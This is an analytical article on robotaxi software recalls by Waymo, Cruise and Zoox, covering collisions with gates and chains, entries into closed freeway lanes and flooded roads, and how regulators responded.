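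Later reports are better evidence because every car had the update by then. Copies on Platform Aeronaut describe at least 13 collisions with chains, gates and other movable barriers between April 2025 and June 2026. Six involved chains, at speeds of 2 to 8 miles per hour. The robotaxi wasn't clearly to blame in every case. In one, a gate began to swing while the car was stopped at the curb to pick up a passenger. No injuries appear in these reports.

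Waymo had claimed only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, and that could well be true, because the fleet had grown a great deal. If it averaged 600 cars in the two years before the repair was complete and 2,500 in the 18 months after, which is roughly in line with the company's recall filings and public statements, the 16 earlier collisions amount to about 13 a year per thousand cars and the 13 later ones to about 3.5. By this estimate the rate fell by almost three-quarters, while the number of collisions per month hardly changed.

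The later count is a minimum, so the real improvement may be smaller. One car hit a chain in Phoenix in April 2025, and Waymo learned of the damage only on June 26, according to Platform Aeronaut. Other collisions may have gone unnoticed. Two more of the 13 collisions, in Tempe and Atlanta, happened in April, before Waymo submitted the recall on May 12. Waymo left them out of the filing's chronology, which ends with the decision to recall but lists no collision after December 11.

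Waymo's cars have also hit parts of gates and driveways that are not really barriers. In Chandler, Arizona, one car struck its underside on a raised gate track in May 2025, and another did the same in June. Both were heading east through a gate opening in a parking lot, at 9 and 10 miles per hour, according to Platform Aeronaut. It may have been the same gate. If so, Waymo did not use the first collision to prevent the second. A person who had scraped their own car there would probably have slowed down the next time.

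### Recalls over other collisions

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have recalled software over collisions with larger, more solid objects, and the filings for those recalls are more specific about which step in the driving process failed.

| Recall | Robotaxis covered | What happened | What failed | Time from first incident to repair of all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | Hit the back of an articulated bus | Prediction | 2 days |
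| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Prediction | 32 days |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Cost assigned to a collision | 16 days |
| Zoox, early May 2025 | 270 | Hit a car that had edged out toward the road | Prediction | 9 days |
| Zoox, late May 2025 | 270 | Began to move beside a fallen scooter rider | Detection | 13 days |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Detection or response | More than 2 years |

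The gate collisions took far longer to fix than the problems in the other recalls, partly because Waymo didn't treat the first few as an emergency. The other recalls also each dealt with a fairly specific situation that engineers could reproduce and test. Gates and chains come in hundreds of designs, some of which move, and a repair that works for one may do nothing for another.

On March 23, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, whose software detected both sections. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the hidden front would move forward and that the rear would follow, even though the rear was in plain view and slowing down, so the car braked too late. Cruise told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall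 Report 23E-029* (2023) that a software release on January 12 had introduced the fault, which went undetected until the crash ten weeks later.

**The towed pickup.** On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of the pickup sticking out into the next lane. The tow truck was also driving straight along a lane meant for turning. A Waymo car came up from behind, mispredicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's account, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), doesn't give the path its software predicted. A plausible guess is that the software expected the pickup to travel roughly in the direction it was facing, which is a good assumption for nearly every vehicle.

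The social media post about the towed tree dates from May 2024, four months after Waymo finished that repair. It suggests that the software still had trouble with towed objects, though it doesn't prove that the repair failed, since the recall concerned vehicles towed at an angle. In its June letter, NHTSA asked about normally stationary objects that the system detects as moving.

Driving software has to treat some objects as more important to avoid than others, or a car would swerve for plastic bags. Waymo's software therefore gives each object a damage score. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 miles per hour. The software had given the pole a low damage score, even though hitting a utility pole can wreck a car.

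That mistake alone wasn't enough to cause the crash. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists other necessary conditions: the pole had to be within the road's boundaries and in the car's intended path, the map had to lack a hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. On most streets a curb separates poles from traffic, so Waymo's cars may have passed many poles safely because they were avoiding the curb. That driving would have revealed little about whether the software treated poles as dangerous. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

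On April 8, 2025, a car in Las Vegas edged toward the road from the side as an empty Zoox robotaxi approached. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would pull out, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. But the car stopped in the shoulder lane, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025). The robotaxi braked hard but still hit it.

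Zoox called this an "inaccurately confident prediction" in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). The confidence matters because a driver can't know whether a creeping car will go or stop, so a careful driver slows enough to cope with either. Software that plans as though the likelier outcome were certain will usually do well, but it will have no room left when it's wrong. Zoox found that the fault mattered only above 40 miles per hour. Two days after the crash, it resumed driverless operation in lower-speed areas, but it waited for the new software before returning to the faster routes.

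A month later in San Francisco, someone on an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the first impact. The incident showed that the software had trouble detecting people lying right beside the car. Zoox wrote that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. The company suspended all driverless operation until the repair was ready.

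### Is a harmless collision a safety defect?

NHTSA was concerned that several of Waymo's crashes had involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", some of them close to pedestrians or other road users. The agency acknowledged that it knew of no injuries, but it was worried about what the same errors might do elsewhere. The software that missed a chain in a parking lot, for example, also has to detect a fallen cable on a fast road.

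Waymo responded partly by telling NHTSA that there was an "exceptionally low likelihood" of a car meeting a towed vehicle in that position, and that both impacts had been minor. It discussed the matter with the agency five times before deciding on a recall. Waymo is probably right about the likelihood, but its cars share their software, so two of them hit the same pickup.

When the recall became public, Waymo gave a more ambitious answer, saying its "record of reducing injuries" over tens of millions of driverless miles showed that it was making roads safer, as Sophia and Shepardson reported in *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions*. It hasn't published what it told NHTSA. The best case for its view is that engineers who work on parking gates for a year could have worked on preventing fatal collisions instead. Making a car more cautious about thin objects could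 also make it brake more often when nothing is in the way, and that kind of braking has injured motorcyclists.

A good overall record doesn't count under recall law, though, and nobody has reliable figures on how often human drivers hit gates, for comparison. About half of all crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. A driver who snaps a parking lot's barrier arm at 4 miles per hour, for example, may leave without telling the owner. The institute adds that robotaxi companies are more likely than ordinary people to report qualifying crashes.

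Waymo has judged crashes individually when that was to its advantage. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica after braking from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) compares that outcome with the company's peer-reviewed model of an attentive human driver. The comparison is fair when someone runs out from behind an SUV, but a similar one for a chain hanging across a parking-lot entrance would probably favor the human, who would have stopped.

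Under NHTSA's reading of the law, it's fairly easy to show that Waymo's software had a defect, because 16 failures is more than a trivial number for a fleet of this size. It's harder to show that the defect posed an unreasonable risk. The known speeds in the reports range from 1 to 19 miles per hour, and a long series of harmless collisions is some evidence that the next one will be harmless too.

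NHTSA's argument is strongest for the pole and the chains, where the software misjudged or may have missed a solid, stationary object. The same error could do much more harm at a higher speed. Waymo's argument is strongest for the closing gates, because human drivers hit them too and the usual damage is a broken mirror or sensor.

No court has had to decide this, because the companies filed recalls without conceding much. Waymo cited its reporting obligations, and Cruise said it was recalling the bus software "out of an abundance of caution". Neither the companies nor NHTSA had much reason to go to court, since filing takes little effort when the repair is already on every car, and it gives NHTSA a public record of the fault.

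NHTSA closed the Waymo investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and gate recalls (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). By then it had collected 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). The two recalls describe 17 collisions in total. NHTSA may have found the remaining crashes too minor or too varied to pursue. The investigation also covered robotaxis that drove into construction zones, a problem neither recall addressed.

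## Why do robotaxis drive into construction zones and closed freeway lanes?

Waymo didn't file a recall over construction zones until June 2026, and by then its cars could drive into them at freeway speed. The company had driven on California highways for years before it began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It has since had to take its cars off freeways twice.

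### Thirteen entries in the spring of 2026

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and entered a construction zone. On April 19, this happened five more times. In its recall filing, Waymo described the closures as pre-planned, so someone could in principle have told the cars about them before they set out. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's "awareness and response to freeway closures", but it didn't explain in the filing how it did so.

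On Monday, May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where construction was under way. This mistake was harder to prevent with advance notice alone than the earlier one.

According to The Washington Times (2026), Elliot Slade was a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars and recalled that the trouble started near a merge. Slade gave more detail in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). About five minutes into a trip on Highway 101, the car tried to merge into other lanes, then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, and someone shouted for the Waymo to stop. The robotaxi eventually left the construction zone, took an exit and ended up in a residential neighborhood.

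Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. The company confirmed the pause to reporters that Thursday, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The pause applied to the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist (2026) noted that it left San Franciscans without a Waymo freeway ride to the airport just before a holiday weekend.

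The recall took longer. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The company's report is dated June 12, within the limit of five working days (NHTSA, 2026).

### Why a closed lane can look like the safer choice

In its filing for recall 26E035, Waymo gave two explanations for the defect. The software could fail to recognize a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo cited only the first explanation for Phoenix but both for the Bay Area, joined by "and/or".

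Slade's account suggests that the other hazards might have been merging vehicles. Where a lane closes, drivers merge into the remaining lanes, often late and with small gaps, while the closed lane beside them is empty. A car that weights distance from merging vehicles heavily and cones lightly might therefore cross into the closed lane.

Planning software typically compares possible paths by adding up what could go wrong on each one, with worse outcomes counting for more. Waymo hasn't published how its planner scores a closed lane, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a truck is merging toward the robotaxi. If the robotaxi stays where it is, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision that the software scores at 1,000 points, so the expected cost of staying is 1 point. The lane beyond the cones is empty, and the only cost of moving there is the penalty for driving in a closed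 lane, K, multiplied by the probability p that the lane really is closed. The car will cross the cones whenever

p × K < 1

With a penalty of 2 points and a probability of 0.3, the expected penalty for crossing is 0.6 points, and the car crosses. Engineers can keep the car out by improving recognition so that the software puts the probability at 0.9, which raises the expected penalty to 1.8. They can also keep it out by raising the penalty to 10, which makes the expected penalty 3 even if the probability stays at 0.3.

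This makes it hard to attribute a particular entry to one cause. The car in the example crossed because the software assigned the cones low confidence and a low penalty, and correcting either would have prevented the crossing.

But the engineers can't simply set the penalty as high as possible, because crews sometimes leave cones behind after they reopen a lane. With a penalty of 10, the robotaxi would stay in front of the merging truck even if the software estimated the probability of a closure at only 0.15, when moving into the empty lane would very likely have been safe. Its other option would be to brake hard, which can cause a rear-end collision.

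### Why work zones are hard to recognize

Roadwork makes a robotaxi's map wrong, sometimes for only a few hours, as when a crew closes a lane at 9 p.m. and reopens it before the morning rush. The software must detect the change from evidence that is often incomplete.

Painted lines can also mislead a robotaxi, because they usually still run straight ahead into the closed lane while the cones cut across them at an angle. Following the paint is correct on almost every other stretch of road, and cones are often irrelevant to a passing driver because they're stacked on a truck, standing on the shoulder or knocked over.

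A row of cones is also mostly empty space. If the cones stand 30 meters apart, a plausible spacing on a fast road, a car traveling at 65 miles per hour passes about one per second. Three or four cones may be enough to show a line, but the fourth is 90 meters beyond the first, and a truck in front can easily hide all but one or two. People recognize the pattern quickly because they know what a lane closure is for. Software can detect every visible cone correctly and still not classify the lane as closed.

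A car can drive through the gaps between cones, especially in slow traffic. At 30 miles per hour, it takes more than two seconds to cover 30 meters, which is enough time to move sideways between two cones without touching either. That would fit Slade's description of a car that accelerated only after passing through the cones. Once the car was inside, its software may have detected only a clear freeway lane with a high speed limit on the map.

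Road closures also vary widely in layout. A closed ramp may have only signs and a few barricades, while a lane closure can have a long diagonal line of cones, an illuminated arrow and temporary paint. Training or testing on one layout may not help much with another, and Waymo's repair for gates and chains probably had this limitation.

When the shared software misreads a closure, several cars may make the same mistake before the company notices. Waymo's 13 listed entries happened on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another.

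### The June repair

In its recall filing dated June 17, Waymo said little about the repair except that it would improve the cars' performance "in and around freeway construction zones". The company promised to update the filing once it had deployed the repair, but later said it had begun installing the new software on June 16.

The July 2 version is much more informative. The new software recognized freeway construction zones better and gave them more priority over other hazards, so it addressed both causes. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is a sensible precaution because it works even if the rest of the repair fails. A car braking firmly, at 7 meters per second squared, needs about 60 meters to stop from 65 miles per hour but about 9 meters from 25. Going slower also gives remote staff more time to respond.

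Waymo made three other changes. The cars would respond better to emergency vehicles when they might be in a construction zone, which may have been a reaction to chases like the one Slade described. Staff would identify planned zones more reliably and try to keep cars out of them. If a car entered one anyway, remote assistance would be able to do more.

That last change matters because a robotaxi already behind the cones has no obviously safe move. Stopping could leave it in the path of a dump truck, driving on could take it toward the crew, and leaving might mean crossing back through the cones into fast traffic. A remote worker can help, but the company would presumably prefer not to depend on that.

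Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The public apparently had to wait another month for freeway rides, which resumed in Phoenix on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), and then in other cities. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*, Waymo said the return covered its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

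The company hasn't published the evidence behind that decision. It could have replayed the 13 recorded entries in simulation and checked that the new software kept the cars out, but that test would show little about how the cars handle closures they haven't encountered.

A month without an entry wouldn't have been very convincing evidence that the repair worked, either. The filing lists entries on three of the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. If such days come at random and the repair did nothing, a fleet driving as much as before would still have had about a 7% chance of getting through the 34 days from June 25 to July 29 without an entry. If the cars drove only a quarter as much on freeways while the public was waiting, the chance would have been about 50%.

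### The autumn entries and California's ban

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9, according to Rivers's account of the next recall.

Press reports conflict on the last three. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported on November 17 that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame the week before. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, connects the Burlingame closure with a passenger's video from May. This seems to be a mistake, because the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated Burlingame as a new incident after those in May. KQED's count and timing match the recall's three entries on Monday, November 9, so the Burlingame incident almost certainly happened that day.

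Waymo listed 13 entries in 38 days in the spring, before the repair, and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, after it. The repair clearly didn't solve the problem, but it may have substantially reduced the rate per mile, because the fleet had grown. Nobody outside the company knows how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period or how many closures they passed correctly. Waymo also mentioned other events in the spring filing without saying how many.

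It's also unclear why the autumn list starts on October 1. Waymo may have chosen that date for its review. But if the cars had no entries in August and September, a later software release might have weakened the repair. New releases can introduce faults, as Cruise found when one of its cars hit a bus.

In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after seven cars entered closed lanes. It doesn't seem to have done the same in the autumn, after the eight entries up to November 6. Rivers mentions no freeway restriction before the DMV imposed one, effective November 11. The autumn entries may have been spread out and individually less alarming, but by then Waymo already knew about the problem and had tried to fix it.

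The DMV concluded that driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The DMV's order became public on November 17, and Waymo announced a nationwide freeway pause the same day. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

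KQED reported that California's ban covers testing as well as passenger service. But Waymo told Newsweek that it would continue testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, so the ban presumably applies only to cars with nobody at the wheel. Paoletto said that to return, Waymo will have to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated road conditions.

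Waymo filed the new recall, 26E086, on Thursday, November 19, along with another about officers directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The two freeway recalls differ in several ways:

| | 26E035 (June 2026) | 26E086 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Driving systems | Fifth generation | Fifth and sixth generation |
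| Defect | Cars may enter freeway construction zones and drive there at speed | Cars may enter closed freeway lanes and continue driving in them |
| Entries listed | 13, on three days | 11, over 40 days |
| Remedy | New software, installed June 16–29 | No final remedy when filed; cars stay off freeways |

The later recall describes the defect more broadly. A crash, debris or a police operation can close a lane with no construction nearby. The change may be only in wording, or Waymo may have defined the problem too narrowly in June. Rivers reported that, as of November 30, the company was still working on a permanent fix.

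### The police traffic break

An incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, which contributed to California's decision, shows why the broader definition makes sense. The highway patrol was carrying out a traffic break, in which officers use their cars to slow and hold back all traffic while someone clears a hazard, in this case debris. A traffic break has no cones, and the barrier consists of moving patrol cars.

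Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo car tried to get around stopped traffic near John Daly Boulevard. It edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and paused, then an officer swerved into the gap. The robotaxi eventually rejoined the line. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, says it sped past traffic, came dangerously close to a patrol car, and used its turn signal at one point.

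Potter says the encounter happened on Friday, November 6. Rivers places it a day after the construction-zone entries, which would be November 10, and KQED also puts it in that week. The later date is more likely, though the video that spread on November 10 could have been a few days old.

Waymo hasn't publicly explained the car's behavior. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, which is the right response to most slow vehicles on a freeway. Waymo said the June repair improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If that description is accurate, the repair might have made no difference on I-280, where there was no construction zone.

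The Zoox robotaxi that drove into a smoky fire scene should also have stayed out. A driving system that recognizes only orange cones and construction signs will miss places like this.

### Would digital closure data help?

Road agencies usually know in advance where they will be working, so they could send that information to the cars. Scott Moura of UC Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies told ABC7 that agencies already feed highway construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Waymo told customers in July that it might reroute cars "for reasons known ahead of time", such as heavy traffic, so it can use some advance information.

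This approach suits the Phoenix closures well. If the fleet's map had marked the ramps as closed on April 19, the cars would have taken another route without needing to recognize the signs. Waymo's operational changes in April and June seem to have been based on the same idea.

Closure data is less dependable for deciding what to do on the road. Crews start late, finish early or move to another lane, and a schedule may list the exits they'll work between but not exactly where the cones will be. A false report of a closure usually causes only a detour, but a missing report can be much worse, depending on how the software combines the data with what the car's sensors detect.

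In the invented example from earlier, with a penalty of 10, the robotaxi crosses the cones only if its software estimates the probability of a closure at below 0.1. Suppose about one lane in a thousand is closed, and the car detects a partly hidden row of cones, which is 200 times as likely beside a closed lane as beside an open one. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 1,000 by 200 gives odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of about 0.17, so the car stays out.

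If the software also has a feed of closure data that lists a closure at that spot and is right four times out of five, the odds of a closure become 800 to 1. But a feed that is usually complete may still be missing this particular closure. If the software treats the missing entry as evidence that the lane is open and lowers the initial odds of a closure to 1 to 10,000, the same cones raise the probability to only 0.02. The car then crosses, although it would have stayed out without the feed.

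Engineers can avoid this by letting the data make the car more cautious but never less. But some closures won't be in any schedule. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the I-280 traffic break, according to Potter, and its officers improvised their response to the robotaxi. Since July 2026, California's rules have let local officials order companies to clear their cars out of an area within two minutes during an emergency, Maxwell reports. That could help at a large fire, but it's less useful for a traffic break, when an officer is driving and the closed section of road keeps moving.

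A faster warning within the fleet might prevent more entries. When one robotaxi enters a closed lane, the company could immediately keep the others away from that stretch of road, though this wouldn't protect the crew from the first car. Waymo can change its cars' routes remotely, so it should be able to divert them more easily than any agency could warn thousands of human drivers. Five entries in one day in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area suggest that in the spring the company either had no such warning or had one that was too slow. Three cars still entered the Burlingame closure in November.

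### No collisions so far

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn entries and mentioned none in its filing on the spring entries. This is weak evidence that the entries were safe.

The two recalls list 24 entries, none of which ended in a collision. If each entry had the same independent chance of a collision, that chance could still be as high as 12% at the 95% confidence level. At the autumn rate of 11 entries in 40 days, or about 100 a year, that could mean roughly a dozen collisions a year. The true risk may well be far lower. But the 24 entries contain less information than 24 unrelated ones would, because several cars entered on the same day, perhaps at the same closure.

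Maxwell reports that Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If the cars returned to freeways and entered closed lanes at the same rate per car as in the autumn, a fleet of 20,000 would do so more than 400 times a year.

Road workers are most at risk because they are on foot in a place they have reason to think is free of traffic. A worker operating a noisy machine with their back to the road may not notice a car coming, especially a quiet electric one. Unlike Waymo's passengers, the workers have no seat belts or air bags and didn't choose to share their lane with a robotaxi.

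In Waymo's defense, people drive into work zones too, often enough that crews park heavy trucks with crash cushions behind them for protection. A fair comparison would need entries per mile for both people and robotaxis, but entries that don't end in a crash mostly go unrecorded when a person is driving, and NHTSA's reporting order doesn't require companies to report them for robotaxis. Robotaxis might compare well, particularly with drunk or distracted drivers at night.

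A freeway ban may also lead passengers who would have taken the freeway to spend longer on city streets, among pedestrians and cross traffic, or to ride with a human driver instead. Gizmodo reported that some Waymo customers said they had switched to services such as Uber during the first pause. If Waymo's cars are safer overall than the drivers for those services, additional crashes elsewhere could offset some of the crashes that the ban prevents in work zones.

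California's decision still seems reasonable. The ban applies only to the roads where the failures happened, and Waymo can still operate on city streets. The DMV had also seen the company pause, install a repair, return, and have the same trouble again. Waiting for a collision would have produced better evidence about the risk, but it would have left road crews in danger.

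## Why did robotaxis drive into flooded roads?

On April 20, 2026, in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The water carried it off the road and into Salado Creek. By contrast, when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, the software had sometimes failed to recognize the zones.

### The car in the creek

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, Waymo said the car detected the water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo defined the defect as a risk that, on higher-speed roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that might be impassable. It left the field for the cause blank.

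The cars therefore detected the flooding well enough to identify the danger, but responded to it wrongly. Waymo described the defect as limited to faster roads, which suggests that its cars usually did stop for floods on slower streets. The software may have treated stopping in a fast lane as dangerous too, and slowed the car as a compromise.

That compromise suits most uncertain hazards. If an object ahead might be a cardboard box or a concrete block, a lower speed gives the car more time to identify it and reduces the damage if the car misidentifies it. But slowing down doesn't keep deep water from lifting the car, and once the tires lose their grip, the car can't back out.

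The car stayed in the creek until that Friday, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Park police gave Waymo access to a trail along the water, and the recovery took most of the day. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the same day.

Waymo had some warning. Two flash flood warnings, both tagged as a "considerable" threat, were in effect in the San Antonio area on April 20, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. If either covered that road when the car arrived, the company had an official reason to keep it away. Another empty Waymo car had got stuck in high water in the city about two weeks earlier. GovTech reports that cars with passengers also got stuck in Phoenix floods, including during a storm the previous September. Nobody was hurt. Waymo left these events out of the recall's chronology, perhaps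 because they happened on slower streets and so fell outside its definition of the defect.

### How much water it takes

The Federal Emergency Management Agency warns that six inches of water reaches the bottom of most passenger cars and can make them stall or lose control. The National Weather Service says that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars, and two feet can carry away SUVs and trucks.

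These depths are so small because a car's body displaces a lot of water. Waymo's San Antonio fleet consisted of Jaguar I-Paces, which weigh about 2.2 tonnes. If the underside is 15 centimeters above the road and has an area of 8 square meters, each centimeter of water above that level takes 80 kilograms off the tires, and their grip falls with the weight on them. The table gives rough estimates for a current of 2 meters per second, about jogging pace, hitting the car from the side. The forces are shown as equivalent weights, and the estimates leave out leaks and the push on the wheels.

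| Water depth | Weight left on the tires | Sideways push the tires can resist | Sideways push of the current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm (8 inches) | 1,800 kg | 900 kg | 50 kg |
| 30 cm (12 inches) | 1,000 kg | 500 kg | 160 kg |
| 40 cm (16 inches) | 200 kg | 100 kg | 260 kg |

The car easily holds its position in 30 centimeters of water, but the current sweeps it away at 40. A lighter car would be swept away in shallower water, which fits the Weather Service's figure of one foot. To decide correctly in a case like this, the software would need a depth estimate accurate to within a few centimeters before the car enters the water.

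The car would also have to measure how fast the water is moving, since the water's force grows with the square of its speed. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA described the hazard as "standing water", but the water that carried a car into a creek must have been moving.

### Why sensors can't see the bottom

A camera records the surface of the water, which may reflect the sky or be opaque and brown. Muddy water looks much the same whether it is 10 centimeters deep or a meter, and a wet road can look flooded at night in heavy rain.

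Lidar measures distance precisely but works badly on water. A laser pulse from a roof sensor about 2 meters up hits the road 20 meters ahead at an angle of only 6 degrees. At that angle, calm water reflects about half of the light away from the car, and mud scatters or absorbs most of the rest. The lidar therefore gets few points from the flooded area. It may also get false points when a pulse bounces off the water, hits another object and returns by the same route, which makes the object appear to be below the road. Missing points are a useful sign of water, but a thin film on smooth asphalt can produce a similar gap.

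Automotive radar works well through rain and fog but can't reach the bottom of a flood, because its waves mostly reflect off the surface and the rest fade out within millimeters below it. All three types of sensor can help a car detect water, as the San Antonio car did, without measuring its depth.

A robotaxi could estimate the depth indirectly, because it has a detailed map of the dry road. Water in a dip settles roughly level, so if the water's edge is at a point that the map puts 40 centimeters above the bottom of the dip, the water is about 40 centimeters deep at the bottom. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its software does this. The method is sensitive to small errors. On a road with a 3% slope, misplacing the edge by 3 meters changes the estimate by 9 centimeters, which is nearly the whole difference between the table's depths for holding and floating. The method also fails if the flood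 has washed away part of the road, and the estimate goes out of date quickly while the water is rising.

Human drivers can't measure the depth of floodwater either. They check whether it covers the curbs and how high it reaches on other cars, and software could use the same clues. But even if a pickup truck gets through, a lower car behind it may not.

### Why not always stop?

A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, especially in heavy rain, when other drivers may see it late. If it stops at the edge of rising water, the water may reach it a few minutes later.

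Most water on roads is harmless. A fleet that stopped for every large puddle would block lanes on every wet day, and passengers would soon stop using the service. So the software needs a threshold for when to stop, but it has no good measurement of depth to base it on.

Even so, once the software has detected water that may be impassable, stopping is clearly better than driving in. Stopping might lead to a rear-end collision, but hazard lights make that less likely. It is even better to turn around or take a side street, as officials tell human drivers to do, but the software has to recognize the flood while there is still somewhere to turn.

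### A recall without a final repair

On the day of the accident, Waymo tightened weather limits and revised maps for all 3,791 recalled vehicles as an interim remedy, to keep them off higher-speed roads when flood risk was elevated. Nothing in the filing indicates that this changed how a car would respond if it still encountered flooding.

Sources differ slightly on the filing date. KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) gives April 30, NHTSA's letter gives May 1, and the published report lists a submission date of May 6. In the letter, dated May 11, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the actual remedy.

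Waymo doesn't appear to have released a final remedy by late November. According to Sinkewicz, neither of the two recalls it filed that month concerned floods. Waymo had completed its first construction-zone repair within three weeks of deciding on that recall, though the repair didn't last. Floods may be harder because the new software would need to reliably tell shallow water from deep. Or Waymo may have improved the software gradually without calling any one release the remedy.

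By the time the recall became public on May 12, Waymo's cars were driving themselves around San Antonio again, but without customers, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). Texas Public Radio (2026) expected rides to resume that week, but they were still suspended on May 21.

### Atlanta floods before the warning

The interim remedy failed on May 20, exactly a month after it took effect, when an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo uses the National Weather Service's flash flood alerts to plan its operations, but the agency hadn't yet issued one, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

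Waymo told reporters that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* that it stayed there for about an hour before Waymo recovered it. Waymo's description makes the stop sound more careful than it was. An AccuWeather story in the Miami Herald describes videos of a Waymo car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights, probably deeper than anything in the table above. The story also mentions a separate ride, documented by a local newspaper reporter, in which a Waymo car repeatedly tried to drive through flooded streets.

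These events may not be examples of the recalled defect, because the streets may have been too slow to count as "higher speed roadways". If they were too slow, Waymo had defined the problem too narrowly, and its cars could also drive into floods on ordinary city streets.

Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston because of severe weather. By May 25, it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). NHTSA said it was in touch with the company about Atlanta and would act if necessary.

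### The San Francisco storm

Waymo tracked the storm of November 18, 2026, and reduced its San Francisco fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, a summary of press reports. Cars still got into trouble, and Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m.

At about 10:20, water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed the car, wrote that it was in the shallowest flooded lane. Several Waymo cars were apparently stalled on the street, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

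A passenger, Edward Frazer, posted at about the same time that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo car trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay. The car had pulled over at least ten times as it came to flooded streets, and he could no longer reach customer support. If that timing is right, the trip began around 8:50, so the car may have been having trouble for two hours before Waymo suspended the service.

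The Oak Street car stopped at water that other drivers could apparently cross, which was the opposite of the San Antonio car's mistake and less dangerous. If Waymo had made its cars more cautious around water since the spring, more stops like this would be likely. But its cars may have stopped for water on city streets like Oak Street all along.

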